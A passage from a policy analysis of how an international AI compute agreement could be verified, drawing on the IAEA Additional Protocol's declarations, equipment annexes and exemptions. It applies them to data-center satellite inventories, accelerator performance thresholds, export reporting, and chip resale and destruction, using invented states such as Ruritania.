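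On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed public labels for individual data centers, and the first should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The labels will grade efficiency, so they will not show how many accelerators a building contains. A July draft, summarised in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), let operators report unfinished data centers voluntarily but exempted those that support defence. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out some of the sites that other governments would most want to know about.

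### Satellite inventories

Satellite inventories do not depend on operators' cooperation. Epoch AI began its current one in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The wide interval reflects uncertainty about the world total.

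Analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They estimate cooling capacity from the type of equipment and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they first mistook the condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

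The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. The images work less well for some buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of the company's own accelerators. Epoch AI may also miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could have substantial computing power. Wasil and colleagues mention that a government could try to hide a data center by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant.

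Even a perfect image would not show who is using the machines, and companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so only a declaration or a leak could identify the users. If a site is already on the list, however, an analyst could estimate the power of H-1 and H-2 from their chillers before Ruritania's report arrived, so Birch would be taking a considerable risk if it declared 100 MW instead of 200.

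## Listing equipment and reporting its manufacture and export

An analyst who counts the chillers on a roof can only estimate how many accelerators the hall below might hold. The factory that made the accelerators and the company that shipped them have exact figures. The Additional Protocol requires states to report on the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment, using two lists:

- **Annex I** names 15 activities, nearly all of them manufacturing. Under Article 2.a.(iv), a state describes the "scale of operations" at each location where someone carries out one of them.
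- **Annex II** names equipment and non-nuclear materials. Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state reports its exports of these items every quarter, and confirms an import if the IAEA asks.

### What the annexes cover

The activities in Annex I fall into three groups:

| Purpose | Activities |
|---|---|
| Enrichment | Making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges; making diffusion barriers, laser systems, electromagnetic separators, chemical-exchange columns, separation nozzles or uranium plasma systems |
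| Reactors | Making zirconium tubes (which hold the fuel), heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite or control rods |
| Handling used fuel | Making transport flasks, fuel-chopping machines, or tanks designed to prevent an accidental chain reaction; building hot cells |

The Protocol does not define "scale of operations". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the drafts called for annual production and production capacity. The United States wanted to spot any gross disparity between the two. Brazil and Belgium considered production figures too sensitive, and Germany argued that order-of-magnitude estimates would do. The committee chose the vaguer "scale of operations" and agreed only that the figures need not be precise. The IAEA suggests giving either the approximate capacity and how much of it the factory used, or just the output.

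In the IAEA's example, Specialty Metals Co. in the fictional state of Ruritania can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and runs at 60 percent of capacity. All but about 10 tonnes goes to non-nuclear customers, but Ruritania still has to declare the factory. It would not have to declare a workshop that could make rotor tubes but did not. Maintenance does not have to be declared either, although IAEA staff argued that a state using such equipment would certainly have to service it, even if the equipment came from abroad.

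Annex II is 42 pages long and covers reactors and their materials, and equipment for fuel fabrication, enrichment, reprocessing, uranium conversion and heavy-water production. The negotiators accepted it with little debate because they took it from an existing list, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List. The group's member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, and the list covers items that a supplier should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The IAEA had used a version of the list for the voluntary reporting scheme of 1993.

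Under early drafts, states would have reported export licences. China objected that a licence does not mean anything was shipped, and the final text covers actual exports. A state that exported nothing in a quarter must still send a form marked "Nothing to declare", so the IAEA can tell a quarter without exports from a missing report.

### Defining an item by measurement or by purpose

Some entries define items by measurable properties. Graphite is nuclear-grade if its impurities absorb no more neutrons than five parts per million of boron would, and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. Hot cells are covered if a single cell or a group of connected cells has a total volume of at least six cubic metres, shielding equivalent to half a metre of dense concrete, and equipment for remote operation. Ruritania therefore has to declare ten connected cells, 32 cubic metres in all,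 that a company is building to process medical isotopes. An inspector can use instruments to check whether an item meets such a definition, and the owner's intentions do not matter. But a builder can avoid the reporting requirement by limiting the volume to 5.9 cubic metres.

Many Annex II entries cover items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, a phrase from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A reactor pressure vessel, for example, is a metal vessel especially designed or prepared to hold a reactor core. This wording means that makers of ordinary tanks don't have to report them, but it also leaves out general-purpose machinery. Making centrifuge rotor tubes is an Annex I activity, but the flow-forming machines that can shape metal into these tubes are not in Annex II because they also have other uses.

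Belgium wanted to limit all export reporting to items designed for nuclear use. The United States replied that this test would be subjective, since it would depend on what the exporting country believed. A similar problem arose when some delegations wanted states to report the manufacture of heavy water only if it was "for nuclear reactor use". Australia and others pointed out that a state with a heavy-water reactor would then have to declare its heavy-water plant, while a state with the same plant and no such reactor would not. The plant in the state without a reactor is the more suspicious of the two. The committee left the phrase out of Annex I, but it remained in the definitions in Annex II. When Australia said it took the duty to cover heavy water made for any purpose, Germany answered that not being very explicit sometimes helps consensus.

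A measurement can also become less useful when technology changes. Annex II exempts reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) points out that a reactor running on the thorium fuel cycle produces no plutonium, so the annex does not explicitly cover it at any size. The reactor produces uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb.

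### An amendment procedure nobody has used

The negotiators expected the lists to become outdated. Under Article 16.b, the IAEA Board can amend either annex on the advice of an "open-ended working group of experts", which any member state may join. The change takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol. Spain and Mexico, which did not always have a seat on the Board, wanted the General Conference to approve amendments too, and Egypt wanted each state to have to agree. Belgium proposed the working group as a compromise.

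*Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Board had never amended either annex as of May 2023, and no amendment appears to have followed. The only serious attempt began in 2005, when the Board set up a committee to consider stronger safeguards. IAEA staff suggested that the committee recommend a working group on the annexes, but it met six times in two years and could not agree on any recommendations.

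The suppliers kept revising their Trigger List, but Annex II matches the second revision, from October 1995. The fifteenth came out on 21 April 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Sevini and colleagues count ten substantial additions between 1997 and 2013 that Annex II lacks, including heat exchangers, neutron detectors and special valves for enrichment plants. Four of the ten date from 1997, the year the Board approved the annex. A government in the group therefore controls exports of these valves but has no duty to report those exports to the IAEA. The Trigger List also covers technology and software, so sending the drawings for a listed machine abroad may need a licence, while Annex II covers only the machine.

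The annexes have still not been updated. Goodman and Stern (2023) write in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that, after so many years, even the simplified procedure for amending them has come to look like a significant hurdle. Sevini and colleagues add that some governments may fear having to change their national laws, and that IAEA staff and member states would each prefer the other to act first.

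An AI agreement could not rely on an equipment list that stayed the same for decades. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that a technical body's yearly update took effect unless, for example, a third of the member states objected within 60 days.

### Measuring an accelerator

The most developed list of AI hardware is part of the US export controls. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List defines advanced chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

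TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion single operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 500 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000

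With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, and its score is again 16,000. Multiplying speed by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision.

The correction is less successful for newer chips. A B300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits:

8-bit: 2 × 2,500 × 8 = 40,000

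4-bit: 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

The rule takes the highest value, so the B300's TPP is about 60,000, or 3.75 times that of an H100. In Epoch AI's comparison at 8 bits, the B300 is only 2.5 times as powerful. An inventory of 10,000 B300s would therefore count as 37,500 H100s by the first measure or 25,000 by the second, and an agreement would have to specify which measure to use.

The US list also uses performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced circuitry. Without it, a manufacturer could divide a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a low TPP. The Commerce Department set these thresholds in October 2023:

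| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The B300 exceeds the main threshold more than twelvefold. The department's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It changes which destinations and customers need a licence, but its summary mentions no change to these thresholds.

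### Performance, name or purpose

A declaration list could also identify chips by product name or by design purpose. Each method has its own gaps:

| Listing by | Entry for a B300 | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "TPP of 4,800 or more" | Covers new chips and those a company makes for itself | Chips designed to score just below the threshold |
| Product name | "Nvidia B300" | A customs officer can check the label | Renamed versions, and anything released since the last update |
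| Design purpose | "Designed or marketed for data centers" | Covers weak chips sold for AI | Gaming cards that buyers use for AI |

The US list selects chips by both performance and intended use. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt, whatever its performance density, if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. Without this exemption, the list would include many ordinary graphics cards.

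An AI list should probably define equipment by its performance, because that is the only one of the three that would apply to an unfamiliar chip on the day it appeared. The verification body could also publish the names of products that meet the definition, to help customs officers. A product that met the definition would still be covered if it was not named.

Nvidia has twice responded to American export thresholds by designing chips for China that fall below them. The first rule, in October 2022, covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which matched the computing power of its A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400, and its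 density is about 2.9, against 3.2. The H20 also reads its memory faster than an H100 does, which matters a great deal for running trained models but does not affect its TPP. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it anyway.

A declaration would give manufacturers much less reason to design chips that fall below the threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 because it could not sell a listed chip in China without a licence, whereas a chip on a declaration list would only need a form. Negotiators could therefore set the threshold well below the American one, perhaps at a TPP of 1,000 for data-center chips, and accept some unnecessary reports.

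They would still have to deal with large numbers of weak chips. By TPP, about 6.8 H20s equal one H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 68,000 H20s. It would take about 178,000 chips with a TPP of 900, which is below even the lower threshold. In practice, so many chips would be slower than the 10,000 H100s because they would have to exchange more data, and they would need more power and space. But a government that wanted to avoid a declaration might accept these drawbacks.

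Scher and Thiergart cite the American list as a model for deciding which chips to monitor and which to ignore. Ignoring a weak chip is risky if someone can buy 178,000 of them. A second rule could cover chips that go to one customer within a year if their combined TPP exceeds 16 million, equal to 1,000 H100s. About 17,800 of the weak chips would reach that threshold. A buyer could split the order among subsidiaries, so exporters would have to add up sales by parent company.

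### Memory, networks and chipmaking machines

Which other hardware belongs on the lists? The nuclear negotiators faced a similar question about beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of advanced nuclear weapons. Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official, distinguished items that prove a process exists from items that merely suggest one. Beryllium only suggests a nuclear process, because other materials can do the same job. Tritium, though not itself nuclear material, shows that there is nuclear material somewhere, since in practice it comes from reactors. The committee still left all three out to reach consensus. An AI list could use the same distinction:

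| Item | Annex I (manufacture) | Annex II (export) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes | Yes | They supply the computing power |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes | Leading accelerators need it, and it has few other large uses |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | Yes | Equipment only | Almost every leading accelerator passes through this step |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Yes | Yes | Necessary for accelerators, but also used for phone chips |
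| Fast network switches | No | Above a set speed | They suggest a large cluster, but ordinary data centers use them too |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. It would be especially useful to inspectors because they could compare it with the output of accelerators. A B300 uses eight stacks. If memory makers reported delivering 2.4 million stacks to a packaging plant that made only B300s, the plant could have made at most:

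2,400,000 ÷ 8 = 300,000 accelerators

If it declared 250,000, it would have to account for 400,000 stacks, which might be in storage or might have failed testing.

An AI version of Annex I would need exact counts, preferably with serial numbers. If the plant reported only an approximate scale of operations, accurate to within 10 percent, it could hide 30,000 B300s, enough to complete the 90-day training run from the earlier example in about 12 days. The nuclear annex can accept approximate figures because inspectors measure the nuclear material separately.

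A contract manufacturer that makes chips to a customer's design may never learn how the finished chips perform. American rules therefore presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule left manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is not on an approved list. A declaration system could also presume that an advanced chip is an accelerator until someone supplies its specifications.

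### Following a shipment

Ruritania's declarations include an import confirmation. Another invented state, Industralia, has reported exporting 24 control rods to a Ruritanian power station. The IAEA sends Ruritania the details and asks whether they are correct. Ruritania replies that the rods, numbered RBA-CR-1 to RBA-CR-24, arrived on 1 November 2001. If they had not arrived, it would have written "not received".

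An export entry can also reveal a gap in the exporter's own declarations. In June and November 2001, Ruritania exported 55 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite made by United Carbon, but Ruritania's manufacturing declaration lists only one graphite producer, Specialty Metals. The entries are samples, so the IAEA may not have intended the discrepancy. If it appeared in a real declaration, United Carbon might have stopped production and sold old stock, but an analyst would have good reason to ask about it.

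Suppose now that Industralia makes accelerators, and that an AI agreement uses the Protocol's rules. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 contains this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Nvidia B300 accelerators, in 1,500 servers of eight; serial numbers attached |
| Quantity | 12,000 |
| Location of intended use | Delta Hosting, 4 Canal Street, Uratopia |
| Export date | 10 February 2026 |

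The entry counts individual accelerators because an exporter could otherwise describe a rack of 72 as one computer. Sevini and colleagues similarly note that states sometimes fail to report parts of larger plants because they do not think the reporting duty covers them.

Delta Hosting keeps some of the servers and sends the rest to Birch's campus at Lowmarsh in Ruritania. Article 2.a.(ix) covers "each export", so Uratopia must report this shipment even though the accelerators were made elsewhere. The reports then arrive as follows:

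- **30 May:** Reports for the first quarter are due from both exporters. Industralia reports 12,000 accelerators sent to Uratopia, and Uratopia reports 8,000 sent to Ruritania on 5 March.
- **15 June:** The verification body asks Uratopia and Ruritania to confirm what they received.
- **14 August:** The replies are due. Uratopia confirms 12,000 accelerators, but Ruritania confirms only 7,200.

Uratopia should still have 4,000. Another 800, or 100 servers, left Uratopia on paper and did not reach Ruritania.

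The mismatch proves only that at least one report is wrong or incomplete. The servers could be in a customs warehouse, Birch could have returned them as faulty, or someone could have stolen them on the way. Uratopia could also have kept them and reported a false export, or Ruritania could have received them and hidden them. Serial numbers would show which 100 servers to look for, and shipping records might show who had them last. Until it had checked these records, the verification body could not say which state had broken the agreement.

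Even if Ruritania had confirmed all 8,000 accelerators, the verification body would still need to visit Lowmarsh, count the servers and check a sample of serial numbers. The accelerators could have left Lowmarsh the week after the confirmation. During the nuclear negotiations, Austria argued that the IAEA needed to know what happened to items after they arrived, but the final text requires the importing state only to confirm the exporter's information. Two governments could also agree to file matching false reports.

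Nuclear experience suggests that comparing exports with imports is still worthwhile. Goodman and Stern report that IAEA analysts do this routinely and that it has helped them find anomalies. The analysts also use trade records to work out when an activity started or stopped, and some of these timelines have contradicted other information the IAEA had received.

Two changes would make the procedure more useful for AI. The replies in the example arrive 185 days after the first shipment, long enough for two 90-day training runs. Monthly export reports and a ten-day deadline for replies would shorten the delay to several weeks. Importers should also report without being asked. If Uratopia had stayed outside the agreement, Industralia's report would still have shown 12,000 accelerators going there, which Goodman and Stern consider one of the main benefits of export reports. But nobody would have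 reported the onward shipment, so the verification body would have had no reason to ask Ruritania about it.

### Diversion and remote use in 2026

The American rule of November 2026 is partly a response to shipments like these. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to other buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

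The amount of diversion is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of a chip investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, and that lawmakers are examining whether US officials mishandled it. The inquiry does not establish how many chips, if any, reached a forbidden buyer. In a case like this, an import confirmation from Singapore would show whether the chips had arrived, and Singapore's export reports would show whether anyone had openly sent them on. A smuggler would file no export report, so inspectors would have to check whether the chips were still there.

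The rule also covers remote rental, which may not appear even in accurate shipping reports because the accelerators never leave the declared building. It requires a licence for exports to data centers that remotely supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Sellers must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

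"Location of intended use" is enough for a control rod, which works only inside a reactor. For an accelerator, an export entry would also need to name the companies that will use it and their parent companies. Those users can change within a day, so the data center would have to keep updating the list after the exporter files its report.

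## Exempted material, nuclear waste and their hardware counterparts

An export report covers an accelerator's delivery, but the owner may later repurpose, sell or store it. Uranium also has many uses, including paint, ceramics and radiation shielding, and some of it ends up in waste. Tracking all of it to the gram would cost more than it was worth, so the older safeguards agreements left much of it out of full accounting. Articles 2.a.(v) to (viii) of the Additional Protocol require simpler reports on this material.

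### Mines and raw material

Article 2.a.(v) covers uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium. A state declares the location, status and estimated yearly capacity of each, and the country's total production. In the IAEA's example, Ruritania lists a permanently closed mine once, with a capacity of zero. It still lists a temporarily closed mine with a capacity of 40 tonnes a year, because the owner could reopen it.

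Article 2.a.(vi) covers uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for full accounting. A state reports every location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It also adds up the amounts at smaller locations that have more than one tonne each, and reports the total if it exceeds the same limits. Each entry has a code for the intended use: N for nuclear, NN for non-nuclear, or ND for "not designated". Ruritania has 184 tonnes of uranium waiting for conversion (N), 376 tonnes at a ceramics company (NN) and 1,000 tonnes in a national stockpile (ND), so about 60 percent of the uranium on its list has no stated purpose. A state can use the ND code when it has not decided on a use, and inspectors can ask about the stockpile again the next year.

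Under the older agreements, states did not have to report trade in this material for specifically non-nuclear purposes. The Protocol requires a report above the same 10- and 20-tonne thresholds, and a state cannot avoid it by splitting a shipment to one country. Ruritania, for example, sent 4.2, 3.2 and 4.9 tonnes of uranium to one country in three months, and had to report all three shipments because they total 12.3 tonnes. But the rule totals exports to each country separately, so a state could send nine tonnes of uranium to each of five countries and report nothing.

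The duty to report ends when the material reaches its "non-nuclear end-use form". Uranium powder at a ceramics factory is reportable, but the finished ceramics are not. Someone could still extract the uranium, but would need a great many pots and tiles to get a useful amount.

### Exemptions

Once uranium is under full accounting, a state can still ask the IAEA to exempt some of it. The limits come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements:

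| Material | Most that a state may exempt by quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium, weighted by enrichment | 1 kilogram in total |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium with more than 0.5 percent uranium-235 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium with 0.5 percent or less | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20 percent it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so weakly enriched uranium hardly counts. Ruritania has exempted 11 grams of plutonium, 35 grams of uranium enriched to 40 percent and 60 grams enriched to 2 percent:

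11 + (35 × 0.4) + (60 × 5 × 0.02²) ≈ 25 grams

That is a fortieth of the limit, but Article 2.a.(vii) still requires Ruritania to declare the location of every item, even a neutron source containing one gram of plutonium. Iraq used small exempted quantities in its secret research, so location matters even for tiny amounts.

A state can also exempt recoverable material for non-nuclear use, in any quantity. It must declare this material if a location has more than the amounts in the table and the material is not yet in its end-use form. One Ruritanian foundry has 12.5 tonnes of depleted uranium to cast into radiation shielding. Three months later it has 10.5 tonnes, presumably because it has cast the rest. Once it casts another half a tonne, Ruritania could stop reporting the foundry.

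According to IAEA guidance for states, the government must have safeguards reapplied to exempted material before anyone processes it, stores it with safeguarded material or exports it to a new owner.

### Waste and the 180-day notice

Safeguards on nuclear material stop altogether if the IAEA decides that the material is used up, too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or not practicably recoverable. The state must have reported the material first, so it cannot keep material out of the accounts by calling it waste from the start.

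Some of this waste still contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. Article 2.a.(viii) requires states to report each year any change in the location of such intermediate or high-level waste, and to give 180 days' notice before processing it to separate its elements. Repackaging requires no notice. Ruritania reports that it has moved 15 cement blocks from its research center to a waste store. It also plans to start recovering 180 grams of plutonium from a tank of liquid waste on 30 November 2002, and gives notice on 2 May, 212 days ahead. This leaves time to discuss how to account for the plutonium before it is recovered.

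The four items follow a common principle, although the Protocol does not state it. The reporting gets lighter as it becomes harder to bring the material back into nuclear use, and heavier again if someone takes a step in that direction:

| Material | What it would take to use it | What the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uranium compound | Enrichment or fuel fabrication | Full accounts, with changes reported monthly |
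| Uranium concentrate | Purification first | Tonnes at each large location, yearly |
| Exempted metal at a foundry | A decision not to cast it | Quantity, use and location, yearly |
| Finished ceramics | Collection and chemical extraction | Nothing |
| Waste containing plutonium | A plant that separates elements | Changes of location yearly; separation 180 days ahead |

Neptunium-237 is an exception because states report it only voluntarily, even though it can fuel a nuclear weapon and reprocessing waste contains some. In 2004 the IAEA considered the separated stocks too small to justify full accounting.

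### Accelerators in other work

Many accelerators are used to render games and films, forecast the weather or simulate molecules, which an AI agreement would have no reason to restrict. A state could give each holding a code like the IAEA's, for AI, non-AI or undesignated use. The last column below shows how long each of five invented holders would need for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow. These times are based on 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

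| Holder | H100-equivalents | Code | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming café | 8 | Non-AI | 10 years |
| University chemistry department | 64 | Non-AI | 15 months |
| Film studio | 300 | Non-AI | 3 months |
| National weather service | 2,000 | Non-AI | 2 weeks |
| Distributor's warehouse | 5,000 | Undesignated | 6 days, once installed |

The café's graphics cards would probably take much longer, because they have less memory and slower connections. The weather service could finish the run and go back to forecasting long before its next yearly declaration.

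The nuclear analogy weakens here because an accelerator never reaches an end-use form. Casting uranium into shielding changes the metal, and reversing the change takes equipment and time. An accelerator that has forecast the weather for five years is physically the same as one that has trained language models, and its operator can switch it from one task to the other in minutes by loading different software.

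The code may also be wrong from the start, since weather services now use AI models for some forecasts and chemists use them to predict protein shapes. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their draft counts the computing capacity of any chips that could train or run AI models, whatever the owner does with them.

### Exemption by quantity, use or technical restriction

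The draft exempts accelerators by quantity. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or they work together on a task. A cluster also exceeds the limit if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. By the American performance score, only four B300s would fit under the limit, so a standard server of eight would exceed it.

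Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24. The limit is also a compromise with what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

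The nuclear limit of one kilogram applies to a whole country, but the limit of 16 H100s applies to each cluster, so a country could lawfully have 1,000 separate clusters of 16. If those 16,000 H100s could work together as efficiently as chips in one building, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two days. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down greatly, and the draft forbids owners to link exempt chips into a larger cluster or move them to defeat monitoring. But Scher and Thiergart's warning about training across several sites applies too, and a ban on linking is hard to enforce in 1,000 places.

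The rule for uranium concentrate suggests a remedy. Anyone with more than, for example, two H100-equivalents could register them with the government, which would report the national total without listing each owner. A cap on that total would then limit the combined computing power of the exempt chips. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters, on the expectation that few loose chips will be missing once the larger clusters are registered.

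The treatment of small holdings also affects the cost of inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centers would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. This holds only if ordinary commercial chips do not offer a way around the rules.

Exemption by declared use would be much weaker. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing all year, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption could reveal this if a government tried to disguise the work. Temporary access to the code running on the chips would help, because inspectors could learn how each kind of work affects the measurements. A use code is still worth including in the declaration because it gives inspectors a specific statement to check, but it should not remove a chip from the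 register.

A technical restriction comes closest to an end-use form. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting external connections to keep small groups of chips out of larger training runs. This limit would suit the film studio, because each group can render its own frames. But it would prevent the weather service from doing the work the exemption was meant to allow. A simulated storm moves from one chip's part of the map to the next, so the chips must exchange data constantly, much as they do in training.

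A technician could also undo such a limit with a faster cable, unless inspectors sealed the connections. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version, a secure processor that controls what the accelerator may do, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until it exists, the weather service's accelerators should probably stay fully listed on the register, with an extra field for their use.

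### How long accelerators last

Retired accelerators matter because the evidence suggests that most keep working. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud service withdrew its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight, neither because of failures. At an American supercomputing center with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, technicians replaced four A100s and two H100s, which is 0.36 percent of the A100s and 0.82 percent of the H100s per year. The H100 rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two replacements in five months.

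A much higher figure, about 9 percent a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that this figure is based on interruptions to training, and that operators can fix most memory errors by restarting. A register that removed a chip after every reported fault would soon omit thousands of working chips.

How long an accelerator stays profitable is more disputed. In April, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, with an H100 earning $36,000 in its second year and losing more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* expressed doubt that there would be enough buyers for old chips, citing a fall in H100 rents from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

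Prices have since risen. Digital Citizen reports that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 more recently. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports rental contracts for A100s that run into 2029. Barkr's index of resale prices, adjusted for differences between models, reached a record in March 2026, 18 percent above its level in July 2024. By October, used B200s were selling for 158 percent of their original price, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

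These prices reflect a shortage, which may not last. They may also come from few sales, since Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* describes a second-hand market limited partly by resale restrictions. But even if the three-year estimate proves right, a verification body should not rely on it, because it is based on profit, and a government with a secret project could keep running chips that lose money.

### Resale, storage and destruction

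As long as used accelerators fetch high prices, most owners will sell working ones rather than destroy them. Resale is also becoming easier. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened an organised market for used H100s and A100s, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

Resale could move chips from the register into the exempt stock. Suppose Birch, the invented AI developer, sells 20,000 old A100s in lots small enough to be exempt. The limit on computing power alone would allow 50 chips per lot. The memory limit reduces this to 16 for the version of the chip with more memory, but 1,250 buyers could still take all 20,000 without declaring a facility.

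Scher and colleagues would deal with this by requiring 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for every planned transfer, at home or abroad. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction. The table combines these rules with some additions:

| What the owner does | What the owner reports | Effect on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the chip at home | Buyer, address and serial number, 14 days ahead | Moves to the buyer's entry, even if the buyer is exempt |
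| Exports it as used goods | The same, whatever its age or condition | Leaves the national register when the importing state confirms arrival |
| Stores it | Location and the number of the inspectors' seal | Stays, as undesignated |
| Recovers parts | Serial numbers of the processor and memory | Stays until the processor is destroyed |
| Destroys it | Date, place and method, with inspectors present | Leaves when the body issues a certificate |

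Parts need their own entry because a repairer can move a working processor from a broken board to a new one. The draft bans salvaging or reselling parts without express permission. An agreement could require advance notice for stored chips, but the 180 days used for waste would be too long for hardware that its owner can reinstall in a few days. The owner could instead notify the body before breaking the seal.

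Of the three grounds for ending nuclear safeguards, only the last, that nobody could practicably recover the material, fits an accelerator, because computing does not use a chip up and a dispersed chip still works. To remove a chip from the register, inspectors would need evidence of both its identity and its destruction. They could check the identifier stored inside the processor against the register, then watch a machine shred the processor. A label on the board would not be enough, because someone could move it to a dead board. If the chip no longer responded, inspectors would have to rely on the markings on the processor. A scrap dealer's receipt or an entry in the company's accounts would show only that the owner had stopped using the chip.

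Governments might also have a reason to exaggerate how many of their AI chips have worn out. The draft would let its governing council limit yearly production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth, so a country that claimed more worn-out chips might be able to obtain more new ones.

### A yearly balance

With these records, a verification body could calculate how many accelerators a country should have:

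closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified destruction

Here is an invented balance for Ruritania. It counts individual chips, and a real one would have a separate account for each model. If the body counted only H100-equivalents, the total could still look right after someone replaced a B300 with several weaker chips.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 400,000 |
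| Production | + 20,000 |
| Imports | + 90,000 |
| Exports, new and used | − 30,000 |
| Verified destruction | − 2,000 |
| **Expected stock on 31 December** | **478,000** |
| Inspectors' count in monitored facilities | 431,000 |
| Retired chips in storage, from company lists | 14,000 |
| Exempt small holdings, estimated from sales | 25,000 |
| **Stock found** | **470,000** |
| **Unaccounted for** | **8,000** |

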